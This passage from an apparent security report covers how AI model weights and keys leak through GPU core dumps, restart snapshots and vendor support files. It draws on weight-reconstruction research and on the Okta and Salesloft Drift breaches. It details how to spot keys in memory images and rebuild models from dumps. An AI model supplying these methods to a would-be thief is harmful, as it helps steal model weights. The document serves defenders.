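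Wan and colleagues also investigated the causes of some incidents from a single month in jobs that used more than 2,000 GPUs. They found 62 illegal memory accesses, about two a day. Their own engineers' code caused 41 of these, and faulty infrastructure, such as broken GPU memory, caused the other 21. If GPU core dumps had been on with the default settings, most of the 62 would probably have produced at least one full dump.

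Training may produce more dumps than serving because engineers keep changing the code during a run, which introduces new bugs. A full dump from training may also contain a smaller proportion of weights than one from a model server. During training, the GPUs also store the optimizer's data, which is used to adjust the weights and can take six times as much memory as the weights do.

Saereesitthipitak and colleagues studied 18 weeks of failures in a cluster of 918 GPUs that ran about 150 model servers at a time. They counted 5,762 restarts, about 46 a day or two per server per week. Most of the failures were hangs, memory shortages or errors in ordinary software, and raised no XID, the numbered code that NVIDIA's driver logs when something goes wrong on a GPU. An illegal memory access would normally raise an XID, so most of the restarts probably would not have triggered an automatic GPU core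 dump. The data can't show how many would have, because the monitoring system did not link XIDs to particular restarts.

ByteDance's experience also suggests that engineers can handle most failures without examining memory. In 19 training jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing a faulty machine after automatic checks resolved 32.5 per cent of failures. Retrying resolved another 22.7 per cent, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9.2 per cent. ByteDance prefers to isolate suspect machines quickly, even if that means removing some healthy ones, because thousands of GPUs stand idle while engineers look for the exact cause. When a job hangs, its system compares stack traces (lists of the functions each process was running) to find the machines that differ from the rest. None of these methods requires a copy of the weights. Engineers still have to find the bugs in their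 own code, but they can do that later on a test system.

### Snapshots made for fast restarts

A GPU core dump contains weights only if nobody has set the flags to exclude them. A snapshot of a model server contains them unless its designers have found another way to restore them. Dynamo makes snapshots because starting a large model from scratch takes minutes, even when the weights are already in main memory. According to Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, it works as follows:

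1. The server starts completely and runs some test calculations, but does not yet accept requests.
2. It releases the memory reserved for the cache, which is still empty.
3. Dynamo freezes the GPU's work and copies what remains in GPU memory to main memory.
4. It writes that copy to durable storage, together with the server's processes and their main memory.

After a failure, Dynamo loads the snapshot and restores its contents to the same memory addresses. The snapshot contains no users' messages, because Dynamo made it before the server received any. It also leaves out the cache, which can take up most of the GPU memory not used by the weights, so the weights are usually the largest part of the file.

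Such a snapshot is more useful to a thief than a crash dump. It covers all the GPUs at once, so the thief doesn't have to collect eight shares from separate failures. It comes from a working server and includes the software state needed to resume. The operator also keeps it on purpose, in storage that other machines can reach, whereas a crash dump may expire within days. Like a crash dump, it needs its own encryption even if the original weight file is encrypted.

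Dynamo also has a design that leaves the weights out of the snapshot. A separate program on each GPU, the GPU Memory Service (GMS), owns the memory that contains the weights, and the model server gets read-only access. Dynamo disconnects the server from that memory before making a snapshot, so the file records the weights' addresses but not the weights themselves. If the server crashes and the GPU is still healthy, the weights remain in GPU memory and the restored server reconnects to them. If the GPU needs a reset, GMS reloads the weights from storage while Dynamo restores the rest.

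NVIDIA built this for speed. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues stopped servers deliberately and timed their recovery. These are their results, in seconds, for three of the models on vLLM:

| Model | Ordinary restart | Snapshot with weights | Snapshot without weights, reloaded from storage | Snapshot without weights, still in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 106.4 | 40.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
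| GLM-5.2 | 144.4 | 131.7 | 26.8 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 156.5 | 189.7 | 50.0 | 25.7 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the test, loading a snapshot with the weights took longer than an ordinary restart. Loading one without them took less than a third as long as an ordinary restart, even when the service had to reload the weights. An operator of a large model can therefore leave the weights out of a snapshot and still restart quickly. Most of the Linux controls, by contrast, protect secrets but lose information that engineers want.

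A snapshot without weights can still contain other secrets, because it includes the main memory of the server's processes and any storage password or decryption key that they have not erased. If the snapshot contains the decryption key and is in the same storage system as the encrypted weight file, a thief who breaks into that system can get the whole model. In the tests, the snapshots and the files used to reload the weights were on one network file system. An operator could reduce the risk by making the snapshot before the server receives any key, or by encrypting the snapshot with a key that the storage system's administrators cannot use.

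The memory service also changes who can reach the weights on a running machine. Model servers that connect through a local socket get read-only access to the weights, so the operator has to control which programs can use that socket. The operator would also have to test whether a GPU core dump of a connected server includes the shared weights. The agent that makes the snapshots runs with special privileges on the host and enters the model server's container to copy its memory. Someone who took control of that agent could probably copy the weights directly, even if the snapshots never contained them.

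## Finding keys and rebuilding AI models from memory images

A memory image is a long run of mostly unlabelled bytes. A thief, or an engineer checking the image before release, has to work out which bytes matter. A key is tiny, but it has properties that make it stand out. Weights are easy to notice because they take up most of a full dump from a model server, but using them requires sorting them into the right layers and finding code to run them. Researchers have done both for models with up to 8 billion weights.

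### How a key stands out

Most memory is repetitive. Text uses a few dozen characters, program code repeats common instructions, and unused areas are often full of zeros. A good key is random, so Shamir and van Someren (1999), in *Playing ‘Hide and Seek’ with Stored Keys*, proposed finding keys by searching for the places where the bytes look most random.

One simple test counts how many different values appear in a stretch of 64 bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so if the bytes are random, the expected count is:

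256 × (1 − (255/256)⁶⁴) ≈ 57

A 64-character piece of an English sentence usually has fewer than 30 different characters. The test works best on long keys, such as the private keys used in RSA, a common method of signing and encryption. Those keys are hundreds of bytes long. A 32-byte key fills only half of the 64-byte stretch, and ordinary data next to it lowers the count. Compressed pictures and encrypted files also look random. This is a particular problem on a model server, where Linux may keep a copy of the encrypted weight file in spare memory, because every part of that copy would look like a key.

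The format of a key gives a more reliable clue. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman and colleagues (2008) recovered keys from memory chips after cutting the power, because the chips keep their contents for a short time, and for longer when cold. Some bits had already changed, so their search methods had to tolerate errors. One method searched for keys to AES, the standard cipher for files and disks. AES expands a 16-byte key into a 176-byte table, and programs usually keep the whole table in memory to save time. Each part of the table is calculated from the parts before it, so a search program can take any 16 bytes, calculate the table they would produce and compare it with the bytes that come next. A compressed picture has almost no chance of passing this test. For RSA, the program can search for the fixed markers that the standard file format puts around the numbers in a private key.

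Someone who has data that the key protects can also test each candidate. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, so anyone can check whether a number found in memory divides it. A thief with an encrypted weight file can try candidates as its decryption key until one produces readable data, so random data elsewhere in the dump would not hide the key. A 1-gigabyte dump has about a billion positions where a 32-byte key could start, and a computer that tested a million a second would finish in about 17 minutes.

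### Why credential scanners can miss keys

Companies mostly run credential scanners on source code, settings files and messages, where secrets appear as text. A typical scanner looks for known patterns, such as the opening line of a private key file or the prefix a cloud company gives its access keys. Such a scanner might well have caught the Amazon credentials in Cariad's heap dump, which were in plain text.

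A signing key in raw memory often has none of these patterns. A cryptographic library stores the key in binary, without the opening line or text encoding. It may also reverse the byte order, or keep only numbers derived from the key that make signing faster. A scanner could still recognise the text of the key file if it remained in the dump, but a careful programmer wipes that text after use. The library's copy remains in memory, where a thief can still use it.

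Microsoft found no dump containing its stolen key. In 2024 it admitted to "limitations in cred scanning technologies", but it has not said whether these involved text patterns.

An operator has an advantage over a thief because it knows which keys it is looking for. It can search a dump for the exact bytes of each key, in every form its software uses. Instead of the keys themselves, the operator can give the scanner a hash of each one, a short value that does not reveal the key. The scanner can then hash every 32-byte stretch of the dump and look for a match. To find out which forms the software uses, engineers can load a dummy key into a test server, crash the server and check whether the scanner finds every copy. If it misses some, they know which forms to add.

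### Rebuilding a model from two memory images

A thief can use a key as soon as they find it, but weights in GPU memory are only a long series of numbers. To run the model, the thief has to know where each layer's numbers start and end and how the layers connect.

A self-driving car might keep training its model after it leaves the factory, so no stored copy would match the model running at the time of a crash. To check whether someone had tampered with that model, an investigator would have to recover it from the car's memory. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) solved this problem with AiP, a system they designed for investigators.

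AiP needs two images from the same machine, one of main memory and one of GPU memory. The researchers made the second by writing to the pipe that triggers an NVIDIA GPU core dump. AiP then works in three phases:

1. **Finding the model.** AiP locates the Python program in the main-memory image and goes through the list of objects that Python keeps so that it can free unused memory. One of these objects is the model, which leads to the name, type and shape of every layer.
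2. **Finding the weights.** A layer keeps its weights in tensors, blocks of numbers with a set shape. AiP searches main memory for the record that gives each tensor's address, and reads the numbers at that address in the GPU image.
3. **Rehosting.** AiP creates an empty model with the same layers on the investigator's computer and fills in the weights.

The second phase is difficult because main memory also contains records of tensors that the program no longer uses. For example, the first layer of MobileNetV1, an image-recognition model, has a tensor with the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. AiP found three possible records for this tensor and rejected two because the program had stopped using them and their addresses did not lead to the right part of GPU memory.

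The researchers tested AiP on five types of model, each in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. AiP recovered every weight in all 30 models, the largest of which had 94,583,573, and each rebuilt model scored exactly the same on test data as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes for PyTorch models, and between 17 minutes and almost six hours for TensorFlow models, because TensorFlow has fewer direct links between a model and its tensors. AiP also succeeded on two models that were still training, using ten memory images of each taken five minutes apart.

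Having the weights made it much easier for an investigator to find backdoors. The researchers trained some models to misread traffic signs that carried a hidden mark. A detection method that could only send pictures to the model and look at its answers ran for about two days per model and missed every backdoor. A method that examined the weights of the rebuilt models found them all, in about an hour and a half per model.

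AiP requires complete images, so it would probably fail on a core dump truncated by a size limit. But a single fault on a model server can produce both a GPU core dump and a Linux core dump of the same process, which is close to the pair AiP needs. The researchers used an image of the whole machine's main memory, so someone with a Linux core dump instead would have to adapt AiP's first phase.

### Recovering the code as well

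AiP recovers standard types of layer, which any copy of PyTorch or TensorFlow can run. Many companies add their own layers, whose weights are useless without the matching code. *Achieving Zen*, a February 2026 paper by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, describes a second system that also recovers this code.

Python translates a program's source code into simpler instructions called bytecode, which stay in memory while the program runs. Zen collects all the bytecode in the memory image and keeps only the functions that the model's layers use. In an example based on a drone's vision system, this reduced 59,054 functions to 342.

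These functions still depend on other software, such as particular library versions. Zen handles this by assuming that the model's developers started from a well-known open model. It compares the recovered model with a collection of such base models, finds the closest and identifies the differences in their code. It then applies those differences to a working copy of the base model and adds the recovered weights.

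The researchers tested Zen on seven base models and 14 modified versions of them. It identified the correct base for all 21 and got them all running. The largest was Llama 3, with 8.0 billion weights. The most heavily modified, MobileNetV3, differed from its base in 83.3 per cent of its functions. The researchers also tried exporting the recovered weights and structure to ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. Only one of the 14 modified models ran that way, because the others depended on custom code that ONNX does not supply.

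The evidence is strongest for the image models, which scored exactly the same after recovery as before. It is weaker for the Llama models because the researchers did not have the original test data. They instead gave each model 100 text samples and judged whether its output was reasonable, so they could have missed a small error in the weights.

Zen would be less useful against a company that designed its model from scratch. A thief could still get the bytecode, but without a similar open model they would have to recreate the surrounding software. Zen also works only on Python code, whereas the fastest parts of a model server are usually compiled from other languages. Oygenblik and colleagues believe the method could extend to compiled programs, but they have not built this. A company that has modified an open model should assume that a complete memory image exposes both its changes and its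 weights.

The comparison can also help a company whose model someone has stolen or used without a licence. In a mock investigation, the researchers treated the vision model YoloV10 as a suspected copy of YoloV8, although YoloV10's developers had built on YoloV8 legitimately. Zen scored the code as 92 per cent similar but the structure and layer sizes as only 34 per cent, so an investigator who compared only the structure might have missed the connection.

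### Is GPU memory enough on its own?

In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik and colleagues state that no one can tell where tensors start and end in GPU memory without data from main memory. If so, a GPU core dump would be of little use to a thief who lacked an image of main memory.

In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) consider an attacker who reads GPU memory from outside the model server, for example through another machine in the same data centre, and cannot see the server's own records. PyTorch and vLLM store weights in large unbroken blocks, in a predictable order. According to Jain and colleagues, this regularity is enough to reveal the model's layers, tensor shapes and weights.

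Only Jain and colleagues tested GPU memory on its own. They dumped the memory, grouped neighbouring pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the resulting model gave the correct answer to a known input. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes, or 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours. However, they assumed that the thief already knew the model's architecture (the number, type and shape of its layers) and had at least one correct input-output pair.

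AiP gets the architecture from main memory, so the two results are compatible, although the general claims are not. GPU memory was enough to rebuild a model for someone who knew the architecture. Neither test shows that a thief who didn't know it could rebuild a large language model from a GPU dump alone. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred architectures from other signals, such as a model's pattern of memory access, but a thief with a single dump may not have those signals.

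Keeping main memory out of a dump gives the weights some protection if the model's architecture is secret, but not if it is public, as Llama's is. Even when the architecture is secret, many employees know it, and a thief might find it in source code or in the settings files that accompany the weights.

### Scrambling the layout

Jain and colleagues also built a defence, CloakLM, which removes the regularity their reconstruction depended on. It loads the layers in random order and scatters each tensor across GPU memory in 2-megabyte pages. The model server runs as before, because programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations. CloakLM also fills the connection between the main processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying memory through it. Copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

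With the pages scattered, the same reconstruction method failed within the eight hours even on 64 megabytes. That is only 32 pages, but they have a huge number of possible orders:

32! = 32 × 31 × … × 1 ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

This figure assumes that the thief can test only a complete order. A thief who could recognise the right page for each position separately would need at most 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 tests. Statistical differences between layers might allow some of this sorting, and Jain and colleagues did not test the defence against this. They accept that determined attackers may get around the defence, and describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

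Jain and colleagues found that the defence caused no measurable delay in answering requests on models with up to 30 billion weights. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and an operator could repeat it every 1,500 rounds of calculation without slowing the server. The extra traffic did slow loading, adding 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. At the same rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about 20 minutes longer to load, though the servers that run such models have more and faster connections. An operator who needs quick restarts could leave out the extra traffic and keep the rest of the defence.

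CloakLM would do much less against a GPU core dump. It protects against someone who reads the physical memory without knowing how the server's addresses map to it. NVIDIA's driver has this mapping, and the dump it writes appears to be organised by the program's own addresses, since AiP could take addresses found in main memory and look them up directly in such a dump. The pages of each tensor should therefore be in order in the file. The layers would still be shuffled, but a main-memory dump of the same server would show which was which. Jain and colleagues exclude attacks through the host's own software, so CloakLM is not designed to stop them, and an operator who installs it still has to control core dumps.

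### Recognising weights before a dump leaves production

Operators can also use the regularities in weights to check their own dumps. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed that simple statistics can identify the model family a set of weights belongs to. For each layer, they calculated the average weight, the standard deviation (how widely the weights spread around the average) and the share of zero weights, which together form a fingerprint. They compared fingerprints by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match and near 0 when they are unrelated.

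The researchers tested 11 models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. Every model scored highest against its own family, including those that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). The calculation and comparison took about 15 minutes per dump.

An operator could run such a check before a dump leaves production. One fingerprint would cover many fine-tuned versions of a model. But it could not tell a company's secret version of an open model from the public original, so the check might stop a dump that contained nothing secret.

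Deciding what score should count as a match would also be difficult. Lin and colleagues write that models in the same family scored above 0.99, but their detailed results include a Gemma model that scored only 0.97 against its own family. The Mistral models scored 0.94 against Llama 2, but could still be identified because they scored 1.00 against Mistral. An operator checking only for its own model has no second family to compare, so it needs a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.98 would have missed the Gemma model, and one of 0.93 would have mistaken Mistral for Llama 2. A cut-off of 0.95 separates these 11 models, but the margin is narrow and the sample is small. The test also compared models only with each other, not with the caches, pictures and program data that fill many dumps.

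Even a fairly accurate check could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company makes 1,000 dumps a month, of which 10 contain weights, and the check catches all 10 but also flags 5 per cent of the others. About 50 of its 60 or so alarms would be false. That is tolerable if a second engineer looks at each flagged file before it moves. If the system deletes flagged dumps automatically, engineers will lose evidence they need and may look for ways to avoid the check.

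Partial dumps are difficult for a different reason. Lin and colleagues had to run the models themselves beforehand to find where each layer began, and the layers begin in other places if a dump is incomplete or comes from one of several GPUs. A fragment can still give accurate statistics. One 2-megabyte page holds about a million 16-bit weights, enough to estimate their layer's standard deviation to within about 0.1 per cent if they are typical of that layer. But layers in different models can have similar values, so a fragment might show that a dump contains a model's weights without showing which model they came from.

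An operator looking for its own weights can use exact matching, which works better on fragments. It would divide the weights, as they appear in the server's memory, into 4-kilobyte blocks and store a hash of each. A 1-terabyte model has about 244 million blocks, so 8-byte hashes would take up about 2 gigabytes. Apart from trivial blocks, such as those containing only zeros, a single match would almost certainly mean that the dump contained some of the weights, however much was missing. This method fails if the server has converted the weights to another number format, so the statistical check would still be useful as a second test.

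Before either check, the operator can look at how much GPU memory the driver reported writing to the dump. If the driver reported none, only the main-memory dump needs searching. All of these checks are meant to catch accidents, because an insider who wanted to take the weights could compress or encrypt the dump first, and then neither the hashes nor the statistics would match.

### How far the tests are from the largest models

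The table compares the tests with a model of one trillion weights, a realistic size for the largest models, stored at one byte each.

| Test | Largest case | How many times larger the trillion-weight model is |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from both memories with AiP | 94.6 million weights | About 10,600 |
| Rebuilding weights and code with Zen | 8.0 billion weights | 125 |
| Rebuilding from GPU memory alone | 11 gigabytes | About 90, measured in bytes |
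| Running a server with CloakLM | 30 billion weights | About 33 |
| Matching weights to a model family | About 8 billion weights | 125 |

The number of weights may not be the main obstacle for a method like AiP. AiP looks up one address per tensor, whatever its size, and bigger models do not necessarily have more tensors. The Llama 3 model in the Zen tests had 291 tensors and about 85 times as many weights as the largest model in the AiP tests, for which AiP had to follow 940 addresses. Jain and colleagues instead tried segments in different orders, which becomes much harder as the number of segments grows.

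A more serious gap is that none of these tests rebuilt a model that a server had split across several GPUs. A thief with a dump from each GPU would still have to work out how the server had divided every tensor. The server might also store weights in a compact number format that requires separate scaling factors, or use layers that exist in no open model. These are engineering problems, and a thief has to solve them only once for each model, because servers with the same layout divide the weights in the same way. A thief can also keep a stolen dump until the tools are good enough to use it. The largest model that this line of research had rebuilt grew about 85-fold between August 2024 and February 2026.

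## Okta and Salesloft Drift: secrets in files sent to support

Cariad and TeleMessage exposed memory files by accident, but companies also send diagnostic files to outsiders on purpose, usually by attaching them to a support case with the vendor of a failing product. Intruders took such files from the login company Okta in 2023, and in 2025 intruders copied support cases from companies that used the chat tool Drift. Nobody has reported that either theft included a crash dump, but AI companies send files about failing GPUs to their suppliers in much the same way.

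### What a HAR file contains

Okta runs a login service that lets a company's staff reach all their applications with one account. When a customer reports a problem, Okta often asks for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023). The file is a browser's recording of its traffic with a website, and an engineer can use it to see which request went wrong.

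Like a memory image, a HAR file contains secrets because the running software needs them. After a user logs in, the browser stores a session token, usually in a cookie, and sends it with each later request. The HAR file records those requests, so it also contains the token.

Anyone who sends the same token can act as that user until the token expires or the website cancels it. A thief doesn't need the password or a second login step, because the user has already logged in. People usually make a HAR file while logged in and upload it soon after, so its tokens are often still valid when the vendor receives it.

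### The intrusion at Okta

Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, gave the company's account of the breach in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files that 134 customers, less than 1 per cent of Okta's total, had sent to support. Some of the files were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five customers.

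The intruder got in through a service account, meant for use by software, that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely got them by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device.

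In an earlier notice, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), Okta stressed that its support system was separate from its production service, which the intruder had not affected. But this separation did not protect customers who had sent tokens to the support system, because the production service accepted those tokens.

BeyondTrust (2023), a security company and one of the five, reported that on 2 October an Okta support agent asked one of BeyondTrust's administrators for a HAR file to help with a routine problem. Within 30 minutes of the upload, someone at an IP address in Malaysia was using the administrator's session cookie. The administrator had logged in with FIDO2, which is designed to resist phishing, but the cookie came from a session that was already logged in.

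BeyondTrust allowed administrators to open Okta's control panel only from devices it managed, which kept the intruder out. The rule did not cover Okta's API, which accepted the same cookie. The intruder used the API to create an account and named it "svc_network_backup" to resemble BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and staff disabled the account before anyone could use it.

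### How customers noticed first

BeyondTrust found no sign of a break-in on the administrator's systems, but it found the HAR file, which stood out because BeyondTrust's staff rarely created such files. It warned Okta the same day. Okta did not confirm a breach until 19 October.

The password-manager company 1Password had reported suspicious activity even earlier, on 29 September, but Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. A third customer reported suspicious activity on 12 October. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, discovered an attack on its systems on 18 October and traced it to Okta, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Okta therefore seems to have noticed the attack before the customer did in only one of the five cases. The three customers that published their own accounts all sell security products, and a customer with less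 monitoring might have noticed nothing.

Okta's logs had recorded the intruder's downloads, but investigators missed them for 14 days because they searched for the wrong type of event. The support system recorded one type when someone opened a file from within a support case, and another when someone went directly to the list of files. Investigators searched for the first type, but the intruder had used the list. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used, and investigators searched for that instead.

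Okta disabled the service account on 17 October and cancelled the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had opened. The next day it realised that its logs were missing the intruder's last few hours of access. The complete logs revealed more stolen files, and Okta cancelled the tokens in those on 19 October.

In November Okta found that the theft was larger than first thought. Its staff had recreated the intruder's reports and noticed that the intruder's copy of one was bigger than theirs, according to the security company Duo. That report listed the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, according to the news site The Record. The number of customers whose support files the intruder reached is still 134.

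Okta's records cover every step of the leak: customers uploaded HAR files containing tokens, the intruder downloaded the files, and the tokens were then used in attacks. Microsoft, by contrast, could not prove any step by which its signing key might have escaped in a crash dump.

### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, intruders copied customer records from hundreds of companies through Drift, a website chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many Drift customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. Each connection used an OAuth token, which lets one program act in another without a person's password.

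The intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole OAuth tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. With a company's token, they could read whatever that company had allowed Drift to read in Salesforce, without breaking into the company or finding a flaw in Salesforce.

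Google's investigators date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The intruders exported large amounts of data, including support cases, and then searched it for credentials, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google believes that collecting credentials was their main purpose. Long-lived Amazon keys are easy to find with a text search because their identifiers all begin with AKIA.

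Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The intruders had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen.

### What the intruders took from Cloudflare

Cloudflare was a victim again, this time through its own support cases. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the intruders' actions, some timed to the second. They entered its Salesforce system on 12 August. Over the next few days they counted its records and checked how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft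 notified the company on 23 August.

Some customers had pasted keys into the text of their support cases, perhaps as part of a log, though Cloudflare does not ask for them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for strings that matched known patterns or looked random, and found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to control a customer's Cloudflare services. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all, more than a week after the intruders had taken them.

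The attackers did not get any attachments, so a HAR file or crash dump attached to a Cloudflare case would have been safe. A password copied from that file into the text of the case would still have been exposed.

On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the intruders tried an invalid token for a Cloudflare customer's account. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer. A company's support records can contain credentials for accounts elsewhere, so whoever steals the records may attack a different company next.

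The program that tested the token was TruffleHog, an open-source credential scanner. Larsen and colleagues recommend the same tool to victims.

### What NVIDIA's tools collect

Diagnosing a hardware fault in a GPU server may require data that only the manufacturer understands. NVIDIA provides a script, `nvidia-bug-report.sh`, to collect it. According to Debian's manual page for the script, it needs administrator rights and puts information about the machine into one compressed file. The user can email that file to NVIDIA or post it on the company's Linux forum.

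The script usually runs nvidia-debugdump, which collects the GPU's internal state. In an older edition of its driver manual, NVIDIA describes the output as binary data that only its own engineering tools can interpret. A customer can see how large this part of the report is but can't easily check what is in it.

For the newer Blackwell GPUs, the report needs an extra software package to include all the low-level hardware data. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* describes this data as including the state of the links between GPUs, the values of registers (small storage cells inside the chip) and raw diagnostic data from the firmware. The description doesn't mention the main GPU memory or the weights in it.

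NVIDIA's broader tool, NVDebug, runs the same script and also collects data from the server's management controller, a separate computer for operating the server remotely. NVIDIA's *Collector Reference* lists what the tool gathers at each of three levels. The table compares these files with the GPU core dump, which is not on the list.

| File | Does NVDebug collect it? | Memory contents |
|---|---|---|
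| NVIDIA bug report | Yes, by default | None documented, but customers cannot read the binary part |
| Kernel crash dump | Only at the highest level | Yes; it is a memory image, though its settings may leave out programs' memory |
| GPU "debug" and "diagnostic" dumps | Only at the highest level | Possible; NVIDIA's list does not describe their contents |
| GPU core dump | Not listed | Yes, by default; a customer would have to attach it separately |

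The kernel dump is the documented way for memory contents to enter one of these bundles. If the dump includes the model server's memory, it could contain a decryption key. It is less likely to contain the weights themselves. NVIDIA estimates that a bundle at the highest level takes 1 to 5 gigabytes per machine, so a typical bundle could contain at most 0.5 per cent of a 1-terabyte model. But a machine with a large crash dump on its disk might produce a much bigger bundle.

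Engineers can also send memory contents to NVIDIA by following its general advice. NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) recommend attaching a debugger to a failing program and gathering as much data as possible until it crashes. NVIDIA says it can use this data to look for faults in its own software. The guidelines do not specifically ask for a full GPU core dump, but an engineer could reasonably conclude that one would help.

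### How the files reach the vendor

Under the same guidelines, operators should send the bug report to the system vendor that supplied the server. An AI company that rents its machines would usually send it to the cloud provider first. Crusoe, an AI cloud provider, asks customers to attach the logs to a support ticket (*How to Capture NVIDIA logs*). The file could then pass from the cloud provider to the server's manufacturer and on to NVIDIA, and each might keep a copy in its own support system.

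Nscale, another AI cloud provider, asks customers to attach both the bug report and an NVDebug bundle to a ticket in Jira, a widely used system for tracking support requests. Because kernel crash dumps can be large and may contain sensitive data, Nscale tells customers to keep them but not to attach them unless its support staff provide an approved way to transfer them.

The collection tool itself needs a secret, the management controller's password. The example in NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* stores it as plain text in a settings file, so someone who sent the whole working folder to support could send the password too. Nscale's instructions reduce this risk with a script that prompts for the password, creates a temporary settings file and deletes the file after the collection.

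There appears to be no public, confirmed case of someone stealing a model's weights or decryption key through a GPU support file. Documentation from NVIDIA and its cloud customers shows that customers send these files to support and that some can include memory images. It is unknown whether any AI company has sent one containing a key.

### Intercepted error reports

Someone can also read a diagnostic file on its way to the vendor. *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (Der Spiegel, December 2013) describes a hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It reported that the NSA was sifting through the crash reports Windows computers sent to Microsoft, to help it break into those computers. According to HuffPost's *NSA Uses Windows Error Messages To Spy On People*, an NSA presentation called the reports a "neat way" to gain "passive access" to a machine. CBS News' *Microsoft responds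 to report NSA snooped in Windows* describes another NSA document with a mock Microsoft error message warning that a foreign intelligence service might intercept the report.

These interceptions do not prove that the NSA obtained memory contents. Microsoft explained that Windows sent a basic report without encryption and, if engineers needed more, sent the details over an encrypted connection. According to Threatpost's *Unencrypted Windows Error Crash Reports a Treasure for NSA, Hackers Alike*, the security company Websense found that the unencrypted report still revealed the computer's model, its Windows update version and an identifier unique to the machine.

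An intelligence service could use these details to choose an attack that would work on a particular computer. Crash reports may also reveal flaws that the vendor has not yet found. Schneier (2017), in *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information*, quotes a former Microsoft employee who considered the reports very helpful for this.

About 80 per cent of the world's more than one billion Windows PCs regularly sent these reports, according to an estimate in TechCentral.ie's *Unencrypted Windows crash reports a ‘significant advantage’ for hackers, spies*. In early 2014 Microsoft released an update for Windows 7, Windows Vista and two server versions that encrypted the basic report as well. Encryption in transit stops an eavesdropper on the network from simply reading the report, but it doesn't protect the report once it has reached the vendor. Okta's intruder and the intruders who used Drift's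 tokens all took files from storage.

A GPU support bundle would also interest an intelligence service, even if it contained no data from memory. Nscale warns that its bundles may include machine names, internet addresses, serial numbers and software versions. A spy could use these details to map an AI company's servers and find those that lack a security update. There is no public evidence that anyone has intercepted GPU reports for this purpose.

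### Cleaning a file before it leaves

A HAR file is fairly easy to clean because tokens are in labelled fields. A program can blank those fields and leave the rest of the recording, which will often still show where the fault occurred. BeyondTrust noted that Okta updated its instructions for doing this around the time of the breach. If BeyondTrust's administrator had removed the session cookie before uploading the file, the intruder could not have used the file to enter BeyondTrust's account.

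Support bundles from hardware are harder to clean. NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide*, which covers its network processors, suggests that customers unpack the support file, remove private information and repack it. This works only for secrets that customers recognise, and they cannot safely edit binary data without knowing its format.

NVDebug can clean its own logs. NVIDIA's *Document History* dates this feature to March 2024, almost a year before the tool began collecting dumps from GPUs. NVIDIA's *Log Collection Guide* recommends turning it on, but says only that it removes sensitive information. An operator should test whether the feature removes a dummy key from a binary dump. If it doesn't, the safest choice is to leave the dump out of the bundle.

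### Tokens that expire

Tokens would have to expire very quickly to stop an attack like the one on BeyondTrust, where the intruder used the token within 30 minutes. Logging out before uploading the file would be more reliable, if the website cancels the token at logout.

Okta responded by tying administrators' sessions to a network location, so an administrator whose network changes has to log in again. This would probably have stopped someone in Malaysia from using a session that began in BeyondTrust's offices, but when Okta announced the feature, customers had to turn it on themselves.

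Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside services every week. If the intruders stole Drift's tokens by the end of June, as McDermott Will & Emery's account suggests, weekly replacement would have made those tokens useless well before 8 August. But it would not have helped if the intruders could still get into wherever Salesloft kept the new tokens.

An AI company can replace the password for its weight storage in the same way. Replacing a decryption key is less effective, because a thief who has already copied the encrypted weight file can still decrypt it with the old key.

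### Deletion dates

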